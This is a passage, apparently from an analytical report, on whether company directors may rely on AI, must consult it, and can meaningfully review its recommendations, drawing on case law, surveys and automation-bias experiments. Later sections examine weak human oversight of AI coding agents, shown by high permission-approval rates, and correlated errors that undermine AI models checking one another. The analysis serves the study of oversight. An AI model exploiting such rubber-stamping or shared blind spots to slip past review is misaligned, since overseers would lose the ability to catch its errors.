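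Petrin agrees that section 141(e) and its Canadian equivalent don't cover AI tools. Directors who rely on them too heavily may breach the duty of care, and the business judgment rule won't protect them if their reliance amounts to a failure to be reasonably informed. He adapts the conditions for relying on experts as a guide to careful conduct. Boards should use AI output in good faith, make sure the question is within the tool's competence, choose the tool with reasonable care, and examine the output critically in light of what they already know. Directors who do this have acted carefully and will be hard to sue, but they don't gain the statutory protection.

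Petrin looks for the limits of acceptable reliance in American cases outside company law. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider an algorithm's output in sentencing, but only as advice and with safeguards. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California indicated that the vendor of a hiring tool could face liability because employers had delegated hiring decisions to it. The court did not object to the delegation as such. Petrin reads *Mobley* as more permissive but warns that it rested on discrimination law. Neither case is a close guide to a board's choice of shops, where nobody's liberty or equal treatment is at stake.

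In the long run, he expects managers' personal fault to matter much less. Companies would owe outsiders a duty to use AI safely, whoever made the mistake, and managers would answer more for their systems and controls than for particular decisions. Making the company liable works for a customer misled by a chatbot, but it doesn't help shareholders when a board overpays for twelve stores, because the company they own would be paying their damages. For losses of that kind, courts would still have to judge the people in charge.

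### The case for extending the safe harbour

The best argument for protecting reliance on AI is that the safe harbour exists to let directors use work they can't do themselves. If a well-tested system values shops more accurately than consultants do, the same reason applies to it. Yet directors are "fully protected" when they follow a mediocre consultant but not when they follow the better system. Boards can get round this by paying a consultant to issue the system's output under its own name, but this adds nothing unless the consultant checks the output.

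Human experts are also less transparent than the comparison implies, as Rural/Metro's directors found with their bankers. A company can test an AI system on hundreds of past deals, or ask it the same question with the buyer's name removed, but few bankers would agree to such tests. Bell himself cites Natania Locke and Helen Bird, who warned in 2020 that reliance provisions might become too restrictive as software produces more of the information that boards use. A legislature could write "person or system" into these provisions and keep the conditions on good faith, competence and careful selection.

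An AI system is harder to hold accountable than a human adviser. As Mojica points out, it has no professional credentials, can't give sworn assurances and can't be penalized for misconduct. Rural/Metro's stockholders could at least recover damages from the bank. If the directors were protected and the adviser were software, stockholders might have nobody to sue unless a contract made the developer liable. A director can also repeat a question until they get the answer they want, which makes good faith difficult to judge without a complete log.

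These objections are much weaker against a system that the company chose, tested on one kind of decision and put under a named manager. But if that manager checks the output and presents it to the board, section 141(e) already protects directors who rely on it in good faith. Extending the section to AI systems would mainly help directors when nobody is willing to vouch for a system's output, which is when they have the least reason to rely on it.

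## Can directors be at fault for not consulting AI?

Directors can in principle be at fault for not consulting AI, but no court appears to have held any liable for it. The safe harbours matter to directors who are sued for following an AI system's output. Stockholders could also complain that the board didn't use AI and missed something important that it would have found in an afternoon. Several legal scholars expect courts to accept that complaint eventually. It is strongest when the board needed facts from a mass of documents, and much weaker when it needed a prediction.

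### The proposed duty

The argument has four steps.

1. Directors must consider the material information reasonably available to them.
2. Whether information is reasonably available depends on the time and money it takes to get it.
3. AI systems can extract and analyse information much faster and more cheaply than people can, so some facts that used to be out of a board's reach no longer are.
4. A board that decides without those facts, when it could easily have had them, is therefore uninformed.

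This could happen without new legislation, because the rule would stay the same and only its application would change. The third step needs the most care. A faster way of finding a contract clause does make an existing fact more available, but a forecast of next year's sales doesn't exist until somebody produces it, so a board without one lacks an opinion. Courts sometimes fault directors for lacking an opinion, as they did over Trans Union's missing valuation, but valuations were already a familiar part of selling a company.

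Andrew Godwin, a legal scholar who taught at Melbourne Law School, makes the most cautious version of this argument in China Business Law Journal's *AI and directors' duties*. He compares AI with hedging, which protects a business against price changes. In *Brane v. Roth* (1992), an Indiana appeals court ruled that a grain co-operative's directors had not taken enough care, because they never learned what the business could gain from hedging the grain price and did not supervise the manager responsible for it. Godwin concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The co-operative already had somebody in charge of hedging, so its directors neglected a method the business had adopted, which is worse than failing to adopt a new one.

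Godwin thinks directors would be obliged to use AI only in some circumstances. The system must be reliable, affordable and quick enough to help. If it is, the obligation depends on the standards of the company's industry, whether the company can get the necessary expertise at a reasonable cost, and what kind of decision the board faces. He suggests that companies keep a register of possible uses of AI and update it as the technology changes.

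In *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, Helleringer and Möslein (2025) propose an "AI judgment rule", under which a decision made without AI may no longer count as reasonably informed, so the directors would lose the protection of the business judgment rule. They think directors should typically compare their strategies with an AI system's predictions. Courts might even expect boards to use AI to correct their own biases, such as favouring evidence for what they already believe. But a board could still weigh the cost of more information against its value.

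Their evidence that AI informs companies better is thin. The main example is Coca-Cola, which reported a 189% increase in sales from marketing based on data and AI. That figure can't describe the company's total sales, and choosing advertisements is very different from approving a merger.

The broadest version of this claim is in O'Malley (2025), *Generative AI Systems and Corporate Governance, Compliance and Liability*. In a passage that Bell quotes, O'Malley expects the business judgment rule to depend increasingly on whether directors used "all potential value-added generative AI tools". No board could pass that test if it were applied literally, because there are thousands of such tools and new ones appear every week. He probably means something closer to the obvious tools for the decision at hand, which would make his position similar to Godwin's.

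Board Agenda's *Boards may evolve a duty to use AI* (2023) reports that Floris Mertens of Ghent University foresaw a possible "duty to rely on the output of AI". This would go much further than a duty to consult AI, and it would conflict with the courts' insistence that directors decide for themselves. Zhao's *Artificial Intelligence and Corporate Decisions* proposes a new legal duty for boards to use AI to suggest options and then disclose how they responded. This has some appeal because the boards in the Israeli study of minutes almost always received a single option from management. However, directors who have to publish a response to every suggestion may find it easier to accept one than to explain a refusal.

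### Objections

Bell thinks that a duty to consult the whole "universe" of digital information may well be too prescriptive, since boards often have to decide quickly. He sees the core question as whether the board has "sufficient and reliable information to make an informed decision". But he suggests that when a decision involves analysing large volumes of data, directors who want the protection of Australia's business judgment rule may benefit from asking whether they have used appropriate AI programs to check their view. He therefore disagrees mostly with O'Malley's wording, and hardly at all with Godwin.

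Courts also let boards judge how much information to gather, as Chancellor Allen did in *RJR Nabisco*. Helleringer and Möslein quote that ruling but answer that courts still review how the board weighed the cost. Suppose directors considered an AI review of the seller's files but declined it because the seller wouldn't give outside software access to them. Those directors are in a strong position even if the review would have found a serious problem, while directors who never considered a review have a weaker defense.

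The business judgment rule also doesn't require the best possible decision. Langenbucher points out that it leaves room for managers' intuition. A stockholder therefore can't win merely by showing that an AI system would have recommended something better. The stockholder has to identify information that the board should have had.

*Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (Enriques and Zetzsche, 2020) criticises scholars who predict that software will make boards unnecessary. The "fallacy" is to compare today's imperfect boards with a perfect technology that doesn't exist. The paper doesn't address a duty to consult AI, and it expects software to inform directors much as experts do. But a court judging directors who didn't consult AI could easily make the same mistake. In a 2030 trial over a 2026 purchase, the stockholder's lawyer could run a 2030 model on the old files, ask it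 about the clause that caused the trouble, and show the judge an answer within a minute. A fair test would use a system that was on sale in 2026, operated by somebody who didn't know which clause would cause trouble.

Some of Enriques and Zetzsche's technical objections are now out of date, because current AI systems handle vague rules and unusual facts far better than the yes-or-no algorithms they had in mind. But their point about control still holds. Managers usually choose a company's software and supply its data, so vendors have a reason to build what managers want. Directors who consult such a system may mistake a repeat of management's view for independent confirmation.

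In a 2020 journal article quoted by Bell, Natania Locke and Helen Bird described boards as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Directors who reject AI because they can't independently judge how it works may be neglecting the company's best interests, but if they use it anyway, they may be giving up their own judgment. On the second risk, Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that courts should defer to directors only when AI assists human judgment and does not replace it. In *Revving up AI and directors' duties*, Locke and Bird expect the pressure on directors to increase, because better information will lead people to expect sounder decisions.

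Directors may be faulted for ignoring AI or for relying on it, but they can often avoid both risks by consulting a system without adopting its answer. This is harder when nobody can check the system's forecast. If it predicts that a new factory will lose money, the prediction could be used as evidence against directors who build the factory anyway, while directors who cancel it may be unable to explain why the prediction was right.

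### Reading 8,000 contracts before an acquisition

Suppose a company is about to buy a medical supplies distributor for $400 million. The distributor has 8,400 customer contracts. The buyer's lawyers read the largest 400, which bring in most of the revenue, and nobody reads the other 8,000. The board approves the purchase, and a problem then turns up in the contracts nobody read. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

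In one version of the story, a quarter of the 8,000 contracts let the customer cancel if the distributor changes hands. A random sample of 100 would have contained about 25 such contracts. Reviewing the sample at 45 minutes a contract and $300 an hour would have cost $22,500, so the board didn't need AI to discover the problem. If the directors were at fault, it was for accepting that nobody had looked at any of the smaller contracts.

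In the other version, the problem is a single old contract worth $30,000 a year. In it, the distributor promised that neither it nor any company that owned it would sell to German hospitals, where the buyer makes a fifth of its profit. The buyer could have looked for such a clause in three ways. Assume the AI system costs $20,000 to run, catches 90% of such clauses and wrongly flags 3% of the other contracts. A lawyer would then have to spend 15 minutes on each of about 240 flagged contracts, which adds $18,000.

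| Method | Cost | Chance of finding the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers read a random 100 contracts | $22,500 | 1.25% |
| Lawyers read all 8,000 | $1.8 million | Close to 100%, if tired lawyers miss nothing |
| An AI system reads all 8,000 and lawyers check what it flags | $38,000 | 90% |

The case for a duty to consult AI is about as strong here as it gets. The clause's existence is a matter of fact, the clause matters a great deal, and finding it would have cost less than 0.01% of the price. A lawyer can confirm it by reading one page, so the directors wouldn't have to trust the software.

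Even so, the directors may not be the right people to blame. Boards don't review contracts themselves. Delaware's safe harbour protects directors who relied in good faith on a carefully chosen law firm, unless the gap in the firm's work was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent. The law firm is more exposed than the board. A director can reasonably ask how many of the contracts anyone has read and how the lawyers chose them. If the answer is "the largest 400", the board knows about the gap and can decide whether to spend $38,000 to close it.

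The same system would help much less in deciding whether to buy the distributor at all. That may depend on whether its founder stays and whether customers accept the new owner. Helleringer and Möslein accept that predictions mean little where there is no relevant past data. Their example is hiring executives, where research leaves 70% of the variation in performance unexplained. Disney's directors could not have learned from any software whether Michael Ovitz would succeed as president.

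### What a stockholder would have to prove

The stockholder would first need evidence that AI was accurate at this kind of task when the board made its decision. A vendor's claim that its system is 95% accurate is weak evidence, because a system that flagged nothing would be right about 7,999 of the 8,000 contracts in the second version. The useful figure is the share of dangerous clauses the system catches, measured on contracts that people have already read carefully and compared with the share that lawyers catch. The stockholder would also have to show that the system would probably have found this clause and that the board would have acted on it.

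The **cost** of an AI review includes the software and the lawyers' work checking the results. The review may also delay the deal, and the buyer may need the seller's permission to put confidential documents into an outside system. The court would compare all of this with what was at stake, so a review that is obviously worth buying for a $400 million acquisition might not be for a $2 million one.

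**Common practice** is the hardest of the three to establish at present. Bell cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm PwC of 638 directors in the United States, in which 35% said their boards had incorporated AI into their oversight work. In a survey by Britain's Institute of Directors the same year, 62.5% of business leaders used AI in their work, about half of them only sometimes. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, reports a finding by Deloitte in July 2026 that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled or standardized the use of AI in board activities. She nevertheless expects AI to become a benchmark for what boards should know. (She works for Board Intelligence, the company that built the Lloyds boardroom tool.)

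None of these surveys measures how many careful buyers have AI systems read the contracts that their lawyers skip, which is what matters in the example. A board that approved a large purchase without such a review would need a good reason if nearly all careful buyers did one, but a court would find it hard to call the board grossly negligent if only a third did.

In Delaware, even proof of all three might not be enough to show that directors were at fault. Spreadsheets were accurate, cheap and familiar to every finance department in 1995, yet Disney's compensation committee did not breach its duty of care by deciding without one. If a Delaware board did breach the duty, an exculpation clause would usually protect its directors from damages.

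An Australian court seems more likely to be the first to fault directors for not consulting AI, because directors there owe ordinary care and the regulator can sue them. But in the Star ruling, which Bell calls the first Australian judgment to reflect on directors' use of AI, the court accepted such use without requiring it.

The closest existing rule may be one about what listed companies must tell investors. Bell cites *Crowley v Worley* (2022), in which two Federal Court judges said that a company may count as aware of an opinion it never formed but should have formed from the facts it knew. One way to prove this is to show that "reasonable information systems" should have brought the information to an officer's attention. A court could decide that a reasonable system now includes an AI search of the company's own files. That would establish what the company should have known, but the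 regulator would still have to prove that individual directors had been careless.

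## Do people who sign off on AI recommendations exercise judgment?

People who sign off on AI recommendations exercise some judgment, but they often approve wrong ones they could have caught. They do better when a recommendation is easy to check and when they expect to answer for the result. Most of this evidence comes from doctors, consultants and students working alone. The evidence on directors is mostly surveys, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that counted how many directors found an error planted in an AI-written board paper.

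### What directors report

Survey estimates of how many directors use AI vary widely. The accounting firm PwC, which polls American directors every year, reports its results on this question in *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) and *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026). *Board use of AI* (2026), from the accounting firm Deloitte, surveyed company secretaries and in-house lawyers instead of directors. Researchers at NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, surveyed board members for *AI is in Norwegian boardrooms*.

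The two highest figures come from surveys involving companies that sell software for running boards. One is Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, conducted with Diligent's research institute, and the other is OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026).

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 2025 | 556 directors of US public companies | 35% said their board used AI in its oversight role |
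| PwC | 2026 | US public company directors | 40% used AI in their oversight role |
| Deloitte | March–April 2026 | Governance staff, mostly, at 73 US public companies | 71% didn't know whether their board had used AI for meetings |
| NHH | January–February 2026 | 777 Norwegian board members | Three in four used AI in board work |
| Corporate Board Member | 2026 | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% had used generative AI in board work in the past six months |
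| OnBoard | Closed June 1, 2026 | The directors among 531 governance professionals | 92% had used AI for board work in the past six months |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. In 2025 PwC asked directors how their boards were using AI in oversight, so a director who privately pasted papers into ChatGPT could truthfully have answered that the board didn't use AI. The software companies' surveys counted any use in six months, including a single request to tidy up the minutes.

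Recruitment can also affect the survey results. According to NHH and Orgbrain's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (2026), the Norwegian questionnaire went to Orgbrain's customers and to board members' groups on LinkedIn. People who answer an online survey about AI are probably keener on it than the average director. OnBoard also has an interest in its result, since its report urges boards to get a secure AI system for board work. PwC and Deloitte sell advice about AI, although a low figure may suit them as well as a high one.

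Self-reports can also be too low. Most of Deloitte's respondents, who help run the meetings, did not know what their directors did with the papers at home.

None of these surveys tested anyone's judgment. Among the directors in OnBoard's survey who used AI, 54% had it summarize board packs or other documents, but OnBoard doesn't report how many also read the originals. In a poll by IoD Ireland, the Irish directors' institute, 76% said AI summaries should only supplement their own reading, and 6% thought a summary could be their primary tool. These answers are opinions about proper conduct, and few people would admit to a directors' institute that they don't read the board papers.

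Only 8% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey expected directors to review AI output or check its accuracy. OnBoard reports that 88% of respondents whose boards enforced an AI policy thought their board had become more effective over the past year, compared with 55% of those whose boards had no policy. But the first group had only 32 people, respondents were rating their own boards, and OnBoard acknowledges that boards with enforced policies are more likely to be large or well resourced.

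Jørgensen, writing for the World Economic Forum in September 2026, reported that 49% of directors were reviewing which board decisions should remain with humans. The figure comes from her employer, Board Intelligence. Chandler (2026), in *AI in the Boardroom*, puts the sample at just over 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in Britain, the United States, Scandinavia and the Middle East. A board can review that question without changing how its directors read board papers.

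Directors worry about the problem. Hinks reported in *IoD: boards lack AI skills* (2025) that half of the more than 600 directors in a British survey named limited experience and a lack of trust in AI's results as their biggest concerns. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 35% of directors put overreliance that weakens human judgment among their three main AI risks, while nearly twice as many chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property.

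Interviews give a better idea of how directors use AI. *AI use by directors and boards* (2026), for which the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) interviewed chairs, non-executive directors and experts, describes an audit committee that reviews AI-generated findings and discusses them with management. At an AICD event, director Tim Trumper described giving an AI model news of a takeover and asking what Warren Buffett might want to know about it. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) mentions a director at an acquisitive company who asks AI to argue against every deal. Both Trumper and this director get questions or objections from AI and still have to decide what to do with them. But interviewees choose which examples to share, and they are unlikely to volunteer that they only read a summary in a hurry.

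### Managers who asked ChatGPT

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a boardroom. Nearly 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share prices. Each first made a private forecast of the price a month later, according to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025). Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the other half talked to one another.

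The managers who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

The result on accuracy is the weaker of the two. Everyone was forecasting the same stock, so a group that lowered its forecasts for any reason would look more accurate if the price fell short of expectations. A share price is also almost impossible to predict a month ahead, so very little that ChatGPT could have told the managers would have justified their extra confidence.

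They may simply have adopted the system's errors. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked language models to forecast returns from past prices. The models extended recent trends too far, were too optimistic, and gave ranges that were too narrow. Nvidia's price had been rising steeply, so a chart of it would lead a model to extend the trend too far.

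In an earlier experiment by the consulting firm BCG, from 2023, the benefit of using GPT-4 depended on the task. Participants who used it to develop product ideas scored 40% higher than those without it, and they did best when they left its output unchanged. That habit was harmful on a business problem that was beyond GPT-4, where users did 23% worse than people working without it. Current systems could probably solve that problem, but their users still have to work out which answers to leave unchanged.

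### Do reviewers catch an AI system's errors?

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence. The classic experiments used flight simulators. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to report an event, those students missed events that students without it usually caught. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

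These two errors have close equivalents in a boardroom. A director may overlook a debt that an AI summary left out, or may approve a price that the company's own plan contradicts. Overlooking the debt is harder to avoid, because nothing in the summary prompts the director to look for it.

Newer trials find the same weakness when people use language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with access to ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for those given sound recommendations.

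The trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done without any. The doctors did still use some judgment, since their scores would presumably have fallen by much more than 12 points if they had followed every wrong recommendation. But they were trained in the subject they were working on, whereas a director reviewing a valuation is usually a layperson.

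Reviewers don't always improve decisions by intervening more. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI system, but tended to do worse than the system alone when the system was better, since someone who can't tell good advice from bad will reject some of the good. A board that often overrules its forecasting system may therefore be exercising judgment badly.

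Most of those experiments predate current models, which make fewer errors. The fewer errors a reviewer finds, the less worthwhile each check seems. Suppose a board receives fifty AI-assisted recommendations a year and one is wrong. A director who spends an hour checking each of them will spend 49 hours on recommendations that were right, and it takes some discipline to keep checking all year.

### Explanations

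Boards routinely ask advisers to explain their recommendations. In experiments, however, explanations of AI recommendations have often raised people's trust without improving their decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

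An explanation seems to help people catch an AI's mistakes mainly when it makes checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with the help of an AI's suggestion. Solving a large maze is tedious, but following a highlighted path takes seconds. When the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to follow, people accepted fewer wrong answers. When the explanation was also hard to follow, much of that benefit disappeared. People also checked more when a correct answer earned them more money.

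A director can check an AI system's claim about a lease by reading the clause it cites, but can only judge whether the reasons for a sales forecast sound sensible. The length of an explanation can also mislead. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

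A board gains more by asking an AI system for page references, the original figures and the most important assumption than by asking for "more explanation", which helps little. Someone can check each of those three things.

### What approval rates show

AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer can provide evidence that boardrooms can't, because the software can record every approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks its user for permission before it changes files or runs most commands. In *Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. The same post introduced an automated check that would decide many of the requests in place of the user, so Anthropic had some reason to present human approval as a weak safeguard.

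Careful users and careless ones could both produce the figure. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and a sensible person would refuse 70 of them.

- A user who reads every request and refuses exactly those 70 approves 93%.
- A user who pays no attention and refuses 7% at random also approves about 93%, but lets through about 65 of the 70 bad requests.

Telling these users apart requires knowing which requests were bad. A company could plant some harmless but clearly improper requests and count the refusals. It could also measure how long people take to approve requests. Approving a forty-line command in one second is fairly good evidence that the user didn't read it, but a long pause may only mean that the user was doing something else.

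Users can also approve some kinds of command in advance, so the requests they still see are not a representative sample of what the agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many of them had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may be better supervision than routinely approving every request, provided they notice trouble in time to stop it.

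Boards rarely opposed their managers even before AI, as the Israeli minutes showed. A board that approves nearly everything may be passive, or its managers may have learned not to bring proposals that could embarrass them. An AI system that drafts proposals lacks that restraint unless somebody builds an equivalent check into the process, so a high approval rate for its drafts deserves more suspicion.

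### From one reviewer to a board

A board has days and around ten people to consider a decision, while a programmer answering permission requests works alone and has seconds. If each of ten directors independently had a 30% chance of noticing an error in a board paper, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. This is the best reason to expect boards to do better than the people in the experiments.

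The calculation fails if the directors don't read independently. If all ten read the same AI summary and it omits a debt, none of them can learn of the debt from the summary. Giving each director a separate summary only partly solves this, because directors who use the same model with similar instructions may all get the same omission. Mark Freebairn, who runs the board practice at the search firm Odgers, told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink.

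The flight simulator research also gives some reason for doubt. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, found that crews of two were as likely as individuals to miss what the computer missed and to follow its wrong recommendations. Training about automation bias reduced only the second kind of error. Two students at a simulator are very different from a board with a week to read, but the result shows that adding a second person doesn't necessarily make these errors less likely.

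In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), three of the same researchers found that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Directors answer for their decisions too, but they almost never pay damages for carelessness. Having to explain in front of colleagues why they trusted a number may prevent more errors than the threat of damages does.

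The forecasting experiment is more encouraging, since the managers who talked to one another improved their forecasts. But they had no AI recommendation, so it is unclear whether discussion would have corrected ChatGPT's optimism or spread it through the group.

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes an experiment by researchers at two business schools, INSEAD and Wharton, in which boards discussed the same business case. According to Stern's *Aye robot*, executives made up six of the boards and AI chatbots made up a seventh. All had the same agenda and a two-hour meeting, and independent assessors judged the results. The experiment compared people with AI, using only one AI board and one case. Nobody had to approve or reject what the AI board produced, so the experiment can't show how well human directors would have reviewed its work.

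Real meetings are also messier than experiments, in which a reviewer at least knows which question the AI system was supposed to answer. For *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves (2025) joined executive meetings at Giesswein, an Austrian shoe company with $85 million in revenue, to try AI outside the laboratory. They point out that executives face problems nobody has framed for them, often with incomplete or wrong data.

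INSEAD Knowledge's *How forward thinking boards are using AI* suggests that all directors use the same language model for a few meetings, write their own prompts and compare notes afterwards. The comparison is the valuable part because a director whose summary mentioned a lawsuit can ask why the other summaries didn't. Using different models would probably reveal more such differences.

Someone who finds an error must also be willing to raise it. *Our annual Boardroom Bellwether report* (Chartered Governance Institute, 2026) drew on more than 300 governance professionals, 30% of whom cited a lack of effective challenge. Diligent's chief executive told Birchall that AI can help by playing devil's advocate, which spares directors an awkward argument. But no one at the meeting then has to defend the objection, so the board can drop it without much discussion.

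## Does the rule on expert reports fit a human approving AI recommendations?

The rule fits fairly well when the approver has time for each decision and can check the recommendation against independent information. It fits badly when the mistake is in reasoning the approver can't follow, or when there are hundreds of recommendations to approve. Whether people's reasons for trusting a human expert also apply to an AI system matters more here than whether software counts as a "person".

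### The reasons for trusting an expert

A patient usually can't judge a diagnosis on its merits but can still have good reasons to believe the doctor. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked which experts people should trust, and philosophers have since proposed tests laypeople could use. Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* lists four: how credible the expert seems, how many other experts agree, whether the expert has interests or biases, and how the expert's earlier advice turned out. Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can apply such tests well, since it can take expertise to recognize a good track record.

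Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that it can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions are. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that a system can deserve trust without being an expert, and that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Their view is more useful to an approver, since people rely on a thermometer because someone has tested it, even though it has no medical expertise.

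The table goes through the main reasons for relying on a human expert.

| Reason for trusting a human expert | Does an AI system have it? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | Yes, if somebody kept score | Tests on past cases of the same kind, with the same version of the system |
| Independence | Partly: no fee depends on the deal, but the vendor and the person asking can both influence the answer | Somebody other than the deal's sponsor asks the question, and the board can see the full log |
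| Careful selection | Yes, but no licence or professional exam helps the buyer choose | A trial of several systems on the company's own past decisions |
| Answering questions | Mostly, but the reasons it gives may not be the ones behind the output | Source records, page references and reruns with different assumptions |
| Liability and reputation | No | A named manager who answers for the output, and a contract that makes the vendor pay for certain failures |
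| A second opinion | Yes, and cheaply, but a similar model may repeat the mistake | A separately built checker, or a person working from the original documents |

An AI system does best on track record, since a company can test it on past deals. But the results apply only to the version tested. While a banker's skills change slowly, a vendor can replace a model overnight without changing the name users see.

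An AI system does worst on liability and reputation, because the vendor of a general-purpose system loses very little if one board overpays for one company. North and Kolivos (2026), of the Australian law firm Corrs, therefore look for expertise in the person or business behind the system. They tell boards to expect evidence of validation, records of where the data came from, audit logs and a named owner. An owner who can't explain the system's limits is a poor substitute for an expert, but directors can discover that by asking.

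### A second opinion from a similar model

Asking another AI system to check the answer costs almost nothing, so companies will do it often. How much it helps depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors will get past both. If the second reviewer misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, 12% will.

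Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A model checking another's answer will mark a wrong answer as correct if it shares the error. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

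Models sometimes share an error only because the wrong answer is tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this and still found that 38 models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce. They measured the similarity of two models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their writing. After the correction for chance, the least similar pairs shared errors about half as much as the most similar ones. A board therefore can't assume that two brands of AI give independent opinions, but a company could test which pairs of systems make errors independently.

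Forecasts are closer to what boards decide. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions. That figure overstates the problem, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models are also now old.

Other evidence supports second opinions. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had several models solve each problem without seeing one another's work, and used the most common answer to choose among one model's attempts. On 30 hard mathematics problems, this gave 17 correct answers, compared with 11 from a majority vote among that model's own attempts and 9 when a model scored the attempts. The gain was much smaller in science. Agreement also cannot reveal errors that all the models share, and they all gave the same wrong answer on 3% of 198 graduate-level science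 questions and on 14% of the questions in a broad test with ten options per question.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material caught 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model together caught 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

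It seems better, then, to have another system work out the answer from the original documents than to show it the recommendation and ask whether it agrees. For some tasks a simple program is better still. A program that adds up the rents in a spreadsheet can't misread the total as a language model might.

### The Trans Union meeting with an AI system

Suppose Jerome Van Gorkom had an AI system in September 1980. He asks it what price a buyer could pay if the buyer put in $200 million, borrowed the rest, and had to repay nearly all of the loan from the company's cash within five years. The system returns $55 a share, and Van Gorkom gives the board a neat twelve-page paper that presents AI analysis as support for a sale at $55.

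The arithmetic in the paper is correct. Using the real figures, Trans Union had about 12.5 million shares and could put roughly $85 million a year towards the loan, which would leave about $65 million unpaid after five years. So the buyer could pay:

$200 million + (5 × $85 million) + $65 million = $690 million, or $55 a share

A director with no training in valuation can ask Van Gorkom what question he put to the system. He asked how much debt a buyer could repay in five years, but the directors have to decide whether $55 a share is a fair price for the company. The director can also ask who chose five years. If we ignore the interest on a larger loan, the same calculation gives about $62 a share with six years and about $69 with seven. The company's railcars are the same in all three cases, so the figure can't be a measure of what the company is worth.

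Directors don't need special knowledge of AI to ask these questions either. They could just as well have asked them of Donald Romans, the real finance chief, who, Horsey recorded, told the board that his staff had tried to "search for ways to justify a price". A current AI system would quite likely warn that its figure is not a valuation. But Van Gorkom could leave the warning out of the paper, or the directors could pass over it as they did Romans's.

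Instructions to an AI are in one respect easier to check than Van Gorkom's private instructions to his controller, because a prompt leaves a written record that a director can ask to see. The director should see the complete record, since a chief executive who tried ten sets of assumptions might show the board only the last.

### A mistake the directors can't see

Now suppose Van Gorkom asks the right question: what is the whole company worth per share? The system discounts the company's future cash at 10.5% a year, assumes growth of 4%, and again arrives at $55. This time the discount rate is wrong. It should be 9.5%, which would make the shares worth $65. (Under the formula for steady growth, the value depends on the gap between the two rates, and $65 × 5.5 ÷ 6.5 = $55.)

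The system worked out the rate from patterns in thousands of companies' accounts and share prices. Trans Union's tax credits and depreciation make its reported profits fluctuate, although its cash flow is steady. The model treats fluctuating profits as a sign of risk and adds a percentage point to the rate. Nobody programmed this rule, and it does not appear in the paper.

The directors do everything a careful layperson could:

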